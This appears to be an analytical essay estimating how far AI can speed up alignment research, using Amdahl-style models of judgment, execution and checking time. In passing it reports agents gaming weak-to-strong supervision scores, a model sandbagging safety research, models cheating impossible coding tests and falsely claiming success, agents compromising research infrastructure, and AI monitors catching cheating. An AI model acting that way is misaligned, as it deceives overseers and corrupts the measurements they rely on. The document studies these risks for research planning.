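The problem of supervising a smarter AI was the subject of Anthropic's April 2026 study, in which nine AI agents far outperformed two researchers. Wen and colleagues made it measurable by having a model with 0.5 billion parameters stand in for the people and a model with 4 billion stand in for the smarter AI. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from the labels. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

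PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

S is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, W is the weak model's own score, and C is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. The agents scored 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the researchers. The agents' result took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

People also removed patterns from the data that would have let an agent score well without solving the problem, and had the agents work on chat data because the math and coding data were easier to game. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, since most alignment problems have no single measure of success.

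Even so, a high-scoring method did not necessarily work elsewhere. The method that did not significantly improve a production model relies on the strong model's own preferences between pairs of answers, and on the production data these were too weak to correct the labels.

The August 2026 study of ten alignment failures compared its agents with more experienced people. The 28 researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero once Chen and colleagues had excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

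The size of the agents' lead depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea for deception at 20%.

Starting the agents from human ideas did not help, even when five agents working together each got a different one. The vague suggestions in the April study had helped, but even without them the agents reached almost three times the researchers' score. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which made the results much worse because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Choosing a specific method in advance seems to help little when methods are easy to test, whether a person or an AI chooses it.

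The agents mostly improved on known methods. On flattery, 98% of their attempts used one published technique. But Chen and colleagues also ran agents that could only try methods an AI judge considered novel. The judge gave the winning method on flattery a novelty score of 64 out of 100, and the human ideas 36. On the benchmarks, these agents did at least as well as the unrestricted agents. In separate audits, their winning method did worse than the usual one on flattery but much better on power seeking.

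In both studies people had decided what to measure. Africa argues that this is the scarce skill. Africa names five properties that determine how soon AI takes over a research task:

- how cheaply someone can verify the output
- how well specified the task is
- how fast the feedback comes
- how much training data exists
- how many fields the task draws on

A good benchmark provides the first three, so whoever builds it has already done much of the work that is hard to automate. One of Africa's examples is the "persona" that a language model adopts. Researchers could define it as a state that the model's behavior tends to settle into, a hidden variable that explains the behavior, or a cluster of similar internal states. Each definition leads to different experiments, and an agent that does well on one set hasn't shown that the definition was right.

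This argument is about what AI can't do yet, and Africa also listed developments that could quickly change that. Someone might build tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a proposed definition, so researchers could check definitions by experiment. Taste might also turn out to be a product of general reasoning and search, and improve suddenly. One person Africa had heard from thought AI's views on research might be as good as people's by the end of 2026, which Africa called highly speculative.

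By August 2026, the best models were still worse than experienced researchers at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, and most models' scores were hard to distinguish from chance.

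The researchers were not very consistent either. When they scored proposals alone, their agreement was only 53%. It rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences researchers were strongly confident about. It reached 77% once pairs of proposals with similar scores were also dropped. The models had no such discussion, which may explain part of the gap between 60% and 77%.

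At 53%, one researcher's quick choice between proposals of this kind seems close to a coin toss. A group that wants to choose well may need several people to read the proposals and argue about them. Problem selection then takes more hours than it seems to when one senior person decides, which raises the judgment share. If quick choices are that unreliable, AI also doesn't have to be very good to match the way many groups choose now.

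Some choices would stay with people even if AI had excellent taste. Alignment means that AI acts as its developers and users intend, and sometimes they have to work out what they intend. Suppose a model tells a grieving user a comforting falsehood. Whether that is a failure depends partly on what people want from the model. An AI can lay out the options, but people have to choose between them. Such decisions should take little time compared with the research that follows from them, so by themselves they would still allow a very large speedup.

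Distrust of AI models could take up many more human hours. In November 2026 frmsaul pointed to a report from OpenAI that its model GPT-6 Astra had been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety research tasks. A model that did this while choosing problems could steer people away from the research most likely to expose it. Because that research would never be run, no failed experiment would alert them. Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research among the tasks that people are bad at judging, so people might not notice that anything was missing. As long as people can't rule out sandbagging, they have a reason to keep choosing problems themselves, however well the model scores on tests of taste.

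### Interpreting results

Anthropic has tested one part of interpretation, deciding what to do next given the results so far. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Several models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

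Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because both models were tested on the same moments, the increase is good evidence of improvement. But Anthropic says it picked moments when the researchers' decisions had room for improvement, so the 64% is not evidence that the model makes better decisions than researchers in general.

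The selection matters a great deal for anyone considering handing these decisions to a model. Suppose researchers take a detour at 100 out of every 1,000 decisions. At those 100, the model does better 64 times and worse 36 times, a net gain of 28 decisions. Anthropic's test doesn't cover the other 900. If the model did worse than the researchers at just 4% of those and matched them at the rest, it would lose 36 decisions there, for a net loss of 8 overall.

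A researcher could also ask the model for a suggestion and still make the decision. This would only help if the researcher could tell when the suggestion was better than their own choice. If detours take up 20% of a project's time and good suggestions prevent 64% of them, the project goes 1.15 times as fast. The gain is modest, but people keep the decision and spend little extra time on it.

The judge was a Claude model comparing other Claude models with people, so it may also have favored steps that it would have chosen itself. Most of these problems had answers that someone could eventually confirm. In another of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another, found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. People could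 check Claude's interpretation because the jobs stopped crashing.

Alignment results often can't be confirmed like this, and a rising score can mislead. In the April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each math problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak model. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents also worked out correct test answers by changing one prediction and checking whether their score went up.

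None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Some of the tricks also worked on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside as a second test. Someone had to look at how an agent got a high score to see that the score no longer had anything to do with supervision by a weak model.

By August, AI was doing much of the work of detecting cheating. One monitor checked each method's code before the agent could run it. Another scanned all 1,601 attempts afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.8 read the suspicious ones in full and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4% of all attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. People had written the rules, but they did not have to read every record to find violations.

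Monitoring was easier because the agents made little effort to hide their attempts at cheating. Anthropic notes that they still tended to reveal these attempts in their written reasoning, and that future models might not.

Once AI interprets results well, people have little reason to keep doing it themselves when a further experiment can confirm the result. They can check the experiment instead of following all the reasoning that led to it. The case for human interpretation is stronger when the result will count as evidence that a model is safe and no later experiment will show whether the interpretation was right.

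People also delegate some interpretation unintentionally. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to provoke misbehavior in a model. The agent has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report, even though the task looks like execution. A person who reads only the report interprets only what the agent chose to include. To keep all of the interpretation, people would have to read the transcripts, and the judgment share would be much higher than an estimate based on the time they spend reading reports.

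### Evaluating finished work

How long people need to evaluate research, and whether AI can evaluate it for them, depends on what they can check it against. Carlsmith distinguishes three cases.

| Kind of research | How people tell whether it is good | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | A clear metric improved | Lowering a model's rate of flattery |
| "Normal science" | More experiments, or checking the mathematics | Explaining why training on insecure code makes a model malicious |
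| "Conceptual research" | Thinking and arguing about it | Working out how a future AI might evade its developers' tests |

These categories describe how people evaluate research, not how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check the mathematics. People have a good record of judging this kind of work, but a much weaker one in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, where disagreements can go on indefinitely.

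Carlsmith hopes that automating the experimental part of alignment research will help with the conceptual part. For example, researchers could have one AI argue for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, then test whether a person who doesn't know the subject picks the true one. Many such experiments could show which kinds of AI help make people better judges. That could make evaluation much faster while people still have the final say. The experiments are hardest to run on conceptual questions, though, because people don't agree on the true answers.

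Evaluating an AI's paper may also take longer than evaluating a colleague's. Readers usually have good reason to think a colleague was trying to get the paper right. Carlsmith points out that people have less evidence that an AI was trying to. They therefore have to judge the work more by the paper itself, and check parts they would normally take on trust.

Slow evaluation doesn't always have to hold up the research. Carlsmith suggests that AI could carry on while people evaluate what it has produced, and they would step in only if they found a problem. Suppose AI finishes one step a day, people take five days to evaluate a step, and one step in ten has a flaw that ruins everything built on it. If the AI waits for each evaluation, it completes 0.15 sound steps a day. If it carries on, it produces a flawed step after ten days on average, and people find the flaw five days later. It therefore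 completes nine sound steps in 15 days, or 0.6 a day, which is four times as many.

This arrangement doesn't save people any work. There have to be enough of them to evaluate a step every day, and some of the steps they read will be worthless because of an earlier flaw. Continuing before each step is evaluated removes the waiting, but the hours people can spend evaluating still limit how much research the group can do. The arrangement also works only if people find the flaws.

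Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute expect flaws in AI-made alignment research to be harder to find than flaws in human research, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. One reason is that developers train AI on human approval. Suppose a typical human draft has ten mistakes, eight of which a reviewer would notice. Training an AI on reviewers' reactions could remove those eight and leave the other two. Both papers would then have two mistakes after review, but the reviewer would have found none in the AI's draft and might conclude that it was flawless.

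AI may also make mistakes that no person would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. A reviewer could spot that file name, but models can also pick up on much subtler clues to who wrote a text, and few reviewers would think to look for those. Later, AI may rely on arguments that people can't follow. And because AI produces so much, reviewers may feel pressure to read quickly.

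Current models do make errors of the relevant kind. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues say that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' ideas than it would have taken to come up with those ideas themselves. So the argument is mainly a prediction about more capable models and vaguer tasks. It is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how often reviewers miss errors in AI-made and human-made alignment research of similar difficulty.

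Before a company releases a model, someone also has to combine the evidence into an overall estimate of the chance that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Studies that share an error add little to one another, and agents that run on the same underlying model tend to make the same mistakes. People could read only the few most important papers, but if an agent picks those papers, people are relying on its judgment about what matters.

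Bowkis and colleagues suggest a different way to reduce how much people must read. Agents would produce a few new studies meant to capture the findings of a large body of research. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much of the findings those studies had captured. People would have far less to evaluate, but they would also take on any error that ran through the whole body of research.

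People's scientific judgment can be flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists' belief in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. They conclude that developers have to find ways to train AI to do hard-to-judge tasks reliably, not that people should keep these tasks forever.

Physicists could correct their belief in the aether because later experiments exposed the error, but a company relying on a mistaken safety assessment could release a dangerous model before anyone discovered the mistake. This is the best reason for people to keep evaluating for now, even where AI appears to do it better, since that appearance could be wrong. People can't safely hand evaluation over until they have established that the AI evaluates well, and they can't leave that question to the same AI.

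If people could establish that a particular model was a reliable judge, they could let it evaluate thousands of papers and would only have to test reliability again for the next model. The human work would grow with the number of models rather than the amount of research, and the ceiling on the speedup could be very high. If they can't establish this, they have to keep checking the papers themselves, and the share of the work that is judgment still limits the speedup. Anthropic still rated Claude Fable 5.1 "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", so greater human capability is also a reason for people to keep the job for now.

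### Faster output with less checking

A team can always appear faster by checking less. Suppose judgment used to take 20% of a team's time and one in ten of its findings was wrong. AI then makes execution instantaneous, so the team produces findings five times as fast. If the team also halves the time it spends judging each finding, it produces them ten times as fast, but three in ten are now wrong. The table shows how fast the team makes real progress compared with before AI, which depends on how much damage a wrong finding does.

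| Damage from each wrong finding | Full checking | Half the checking |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from the wasted effort | 5x | 7.8x |
| Cancels out one sound finding | 5x | 5x |
| Cancels out two sound findings | 5x | 1.4x |

The team's count of findings would show a tenfold speedup in every row of the last column. If each wrong finding canceled out three sound ones, the team's net progress would be negative.

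Less checking can be reasonable when errors do little harm. If other researchers will test a training method again before anyone uses it, a wrong result wastes a few hours of their time. But a wrong result in the safety assessment of a powerful model could do more harm than many sound findings could make up for.

A team may also check less without deciding to. If checking has to grow with output, as in Liang's model, a team that produces more without adding review hours checks each result less. This also happens when a team relies on a score instead of reading the results. On the chat data where the agents in the April study had developed their methods, they recovered about four times as much of the performance gap as the researchers did. On coding data, the agents' best method did only about twice as well as the human baseline.

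A research group could find out how much of its speedup comes from weaker checking by evaluating a random sample of recent findings as carefully as it did before it had AI. If 70% hold up, compared with 90% before AI, an apparent speedup of 10x is at most 7.8x, and less if other work has already built on the findings that failed.

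## Which parameters decide whether a tenfold speedup is possible

A tenfold speedup leaves only a tenth of the original working time. Amdahl's formula with a term for new checking shows how judgment, execution and checking compete for that tenth. Letting AI also speed up people's judgment gives a small model, which is an illustration and not a published forecast:

time per unit of research = h/a + (1 − h)/g + w

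Here h is the judgment share, g is the speedup of execution, and w is the new checking and rework as a fraction of the original time. The added parameter, a, is how many times faster people get through the judgment steps with AI's help while still making the decisions themselves. The speedup is 1 divided by this time.

Suppose judgment used to take 30% of the research time and execution, which took the rest, becomes 50 times faster. If people judge no faster and have nothing new to check, the research takes 0.30 + 0.70/50 = 31.4% of the original time, a speedup of 3.2x. If AI also helps people judge twice as fast, the speedup is 6.1x, but if checking the AI's work adds 10% of the original time, it falls to 3.8x. Without any new checking, a tenfold speedup requires people to judge about 3.5 times as fast.

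### Changing one parameter at a time

Each row of the table changes one parameter of the 6.1x case (h = 30%, a = 2, g = 50, w = 0).

| Parameter | Value: speedup | Value: speedup | Value: speedup | Value: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution speed (g) | 10: 4.5x | 20: 5.4x | 50: 6.1x | 100: 6.4x |
| Judgment speed (a) | 1: 3.2x | 2: 6.1x | 3: 8.8x | 5: 13.5x |
| Judgment share (h) | 50%: 3.8x | 30%: 6.1x | 20%: 8.6x | 10%: 14.7x |
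| New checking (w) | 0.2: 2.7x | 0.1: 3.8x | 0.05: 4.7x | 0: 6.1x |

Once execution is 20 times faster, it takes 3.5% of the original total time. Making it another five times faster raises the overall speedup from 5.4x to 6.4x. The speedup would rise slightly more if people judged 2.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

Beyond that point, a more reliable agent is usually worth more than a faster one. Going from g = 20 to g = 50 saves 2.1% of the original time, which isn't worthwhile if the faster agent's work needs 3% more checking. If w reaches 0.1, checking alone takes a tenth of the original time, and a tenfold speedup is impossible whatever the other parameters are.

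### How researchers divide their time

Nobody appears to have published timed records of how alignment researchers spend their hours, so the evidence on h is mostly what they say about their work. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* summarizes 22 alignment researchers' answers to a survey that opened in March 2022. They said they spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, but answers varied widely. One person spent 70–75% of their interpretability time coding and debugging, and another spent 60% of their time thinking alone.

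A third respondent, who ran reinforcement learning experiments, spent 50% of their time programming, 20% reading and 15% developing ideas. If only developing ideas counts as judgment, the judgment share is 15% and Amdahl's ceiling is 6.7x. If everything except programming counts, the share is 50% and the ceiling is 2x.

The ten researchers interviewed for Nonlinear's *What is it like doing AI safety work* also described very different workdays. On empirical research days, Alex Turner spent about six hours coding, an hour reading and one or two hours talking with people. On theory days, Turner split the time fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking.

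Ethan Perez described whole projects that took about a month of brainstorming, one to six months of implementation and a month of writing up. If only the brainstorming counts as judgment, the judgment share is 33% for the shortest projects and 13% for the longest. But Perez also decided which experiments to run next during implementation. If these decisions took a fifth of the implementation time, the shares rise to 40% and 28%.

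AI researchers in general give a similar picture. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes interviews with eight of them. Their descriptions suggested that planning and forming hypotheses took relatively little time, although six stressed its importance. All eight said that engineering and debugging took a lot of time. When Owen asked how much time they would save with an AI that could carry out well-defined experiments, one said 60% and another said "hours or days in a multi-month project". Kwa's 50% coding share is also informal, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked.

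How surveys define a task can affect estimates of the time spent on it more than real differences between people do. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software development, cites surveys in which developers spend 11–16% of their time coding, and another in which they spend more than 60%. The second figure includes debugging, refactoring and similar work. Similarly, in Pearson Lab's *Time allocation in neuro* (2016), about 95 neuroscientists reported spending a median of 26% of their time on data analysis, which includes both running the statistics and working out what they mean.

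A judgment share (h) of 30% is a reasonable middle value for experimental alignment research, but 15% or 50% would fit this evidence about as well. With a = 2, g = 50 and no new checking, the speedup is 10.9x at 15% and 3.8x at 50%. Within this range, the value of h alone can therefore determine whether a tenfold speedup is possible.

Better data would not be hard to collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that uses AI to classify what researchers are doing on their screens, with separate categories for directing AI, reviewing its output and debugging it. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, could supply more detailed categories. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. OpenAI has already used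 this scheme to classify what its coding agents do, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Classifying people's hours in the same way would give a much better estimate of h.

Screen tracking would miss thinking done away from the screen. One respondent to the alignment survey spent 20% of their time "staring into space and letting ideas bubble up" and considered this extremely important.

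A bigger problem is that h is the share before AI, and few researchers still work without AI. Shares measured later can be misleading. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a project directed by one researcher in which framing the problem took 8 of about 80 hours, or 10%. If the project would have taken 400 hours by hand, with the same 8 hours of framing, that step's share before AI was only 2%. Teams may have to reconstruct h from the records of old projects.

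### How much AI helps people judge

The best evidence on AI's ability to do judgment steps comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results, but not how well they choose problems. The model describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Each run may use up to 40 hours on a single high-end processor.

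Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same eight tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than this baseline to reach the same score, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On average, a Claude run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The 2.3x measures compute instead of people's time, and the AI made all the decisions, so it is not an estimate of a. People who make the decisions themselves have to read and judge the AI's suggestions. But good suggestions could also save them time. If a team can settle a question with 9 experiments instead of 20, people have 11 fewer results to interpret.

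The tasks also had clear scores and quick feedback, which many alignment questions lack. Since December 2025, the compute advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The models' efficiency at reaching an expert's score is therefore improving faster than their ability to exceed it.

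For vaguer questions, the evidence is only informal, like Africa's guess of 2x for formalization. In the Nonlinear interviews, John Wentworth estimated that thinking aloud with a colleague who asked for clarifications and examples made theoretical work 2 to 5 times as productive. An AI can ask such questions too, but its questions may be less useful. Self-reported estimates like Wentworth's also tend to be too high.

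A value of a = 2 is therefore plausible, but nothing yet directly supports the 3.5 needed in the example. TasteVal's design could provide a measurement. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A second group could take AI advice while still making every decision, and the experimenters could record how many hours each group spent thinking. This would measure the value of a for designing and interpreting experiments that have a score. Measuring it for problem selection would take much longer, because a good choice of problem may take months to produce results.

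### Faster execution and new checking

The evidence on g is better, though it mostly covers coding. If g is 13, the top of the range METR estimated from its staff's transcripts, the example with h = 30% and a = 2 gives 4.9x instead of 6.1x. So execution speed still matters with current tools, but it will matter less as they improve. A company could measure g by timing a fixed set of well-specified experiments with each new model.

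Much less is known about w. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, developers spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information when they could use AI. Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that they instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Current agents need less attention, but OpenAI reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

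Even a few short interventions can make a tenfold speedup harder to reach. If every six-hour task needs one 15-minute intervention, the intervention takes 4% of the time the task used to take. If execution makes up 70% of the research, w is about 0.03, not counting the time spent checking the finished work.

Unreliable agents also make negative results harder to interpret. One researcher Owen interviewed pointed out that when an agent reports that a new method failed, people can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. In Owen's full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), all four participants who discussed reliability said they would have to inspect an unreliable AI's work, which could cancel out the benefit of automation. Another participant thought researchers need to write the code for a new kind of experiment themselves, so that they know which decisions went into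 it when something goes wrong later.

Liang's simulation gives a rough idea of how much w could fall with better agents. If a decision takes 1 unit of time by hand, checking and correcting the agent's work at 30% novelty adds 0.54 units per decision with the basic agent and about 0.06 with the more capable one. The simulation's inputs are invented, but even 0.06 units would use more than half the time a tenfold speedup allows.

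Activity logs alone can't measure w accurately. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026), which describes research by autonomous coding agents, uses the logs of one project to estimate how much time people spent on it. The estimate is 7, 24 or 60 hours, depending on how much of the agents' output people read and how fast. If the project would have taken 600 hours by hand, these estimates imply maximum speedups of 89x, 25x and 10x.

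Time tracking would help here too, since Chan and colleagues include reviewing AI output among their proposed categories. They also suggest that companies follow up random samples of AI-generated work, recording whether a person had reviewed each item, what defects turned up and how long they took to find. That would show how much checking is needed and how much rework it prevents. But people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and some defects are found only long after publication.

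To measure its total speedup, a team only has to compare the human hours that went into a typical finding before AI with the hours that go into an equally reliable one now. It doesn't have to separate h, a and w, though separate values help predict what a better model would change.

### Adding substitution and compute

So far the model assumes that extra experiments can't replace judgment. If they can, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the speedup in the basic example (h = 30%, a = 1, g = 50, w = 0) rises from 3.2x to 6.3x. Each finding then takes 2.8 times as much execution but only 40% as much judgment. If AI also makes people judge twice as fast, the speedup reaches 10.3x.

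However, someone may have to check the additional experiments. In the 10.3x case, each finding takes 2.2 times as much execution as before. If checking grows in proportion to execution, w rises from 0.03 to 0.066 and the speedup falls to about 6.1x. The evidence is weakest for the elasticity, though teams could estimate it from changes in how they divide their time.

The speedups above are for labor. With the labor exponent of 0.55 that Redwood Research uses, speeding up labor 6.1x speeds up research only 2.7x if compute doesn't grow. For research to go ten times as fast with the same labor speedup, compute would have to grow about 18-fold.

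Execution speed would also become important again if tenfold research progress had to come from labor alone. Labor would have to be 66 times faster, so the work would have to fit in 1.5% of the original time. In the example, execution takes 1.4% even when it is 50 times faster, which leaves about 0.1% for everything else.

Better experiment design can make up for some of the missing compute. If TasteVal's 2.3x applied to a whole research program, the same hardware would do the work of 2.3 times as much hardware, and the 2.7x would become 3.9x. But this assumes that people follow the AI's choice of experiments, and that they would otherwise choose about as well as the best expert.

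Companies could learn more about the exponent by recording how a team's research changes when its compute changes. OpenAI's training compute fell sharply in July 2026, when it temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That episode would give only a rough estimate, because researchers also had to move their work to a more restricted system.

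### Combinations that reach tenfold

The table shows how many times faster people would have to judge for a tenfold labor acceleration, with execution 50 times faster.

| Judgment share | No new checking | w = 0.03 | w = 0.05 | No new checking, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No faster | No faster | 1.6x | No faster |
| 10% | 1.2x | 1.9x | 3.1x | No faster |
| 20% | 2.4x | 3.7x | 5.9x | No faster |
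| 30% | 3.5x | 5.4x | 8.3x | 1.9x |
| 50% | 5.6x | 8.3x | 12.5x | 4.1x |

If AI can double the speed of judgment, people can keep directing the research and still reach a tenfold speedup when judgment originally took about 10% of the time and new checking adds no more than 3%. With almost no new checking, judgment's original share can be as high as about 16%. At 30%, people also need extra experiments to replace much of the judgment. At 50%, doubling the speed of judgment isn't enough in any column.

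It is also unclear whether people would still be directing the research at the large speedups in the table. Judging 5.6 times as fast means spending less than 11 minutes on a decision that used to take an hour. That might be enough if AI has gathered the evidence and laid out the alternatives clearly. But people with so little time may approve the AI's judgments instead of making their own, which would bring the work closer to automated alignment research.

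Three hypothetical projects show how the parameters could combine. In all three, execution becomes 50 times faster and people judge twice as fast. The labor exponent is 0.55 for the first two projects and 0.9 for the third, a conceptual project, because it needs little compute.

| Project | Judgment share | New checking | Labor acceleration | Research speedup at fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
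| Raising a trusted safety score | 5% | 0.02 | 15.6x | 4.5x |
| Explaining a model's strange behavior | 30% | 0.05 | 4.7x | 2.3x |
| Defining what would count as deception | 70% | 0.02 | 2.7x | 2.4x |

Only the first project exceeds a tenfold labor acceleration, and none reaches a tenfold research speedup without more compute. To reach that speedup, the first would need about six times as much compute and the second about 25 times as much. Extra compute would hardly help the third, where people would have to judge about 14 times as fast.
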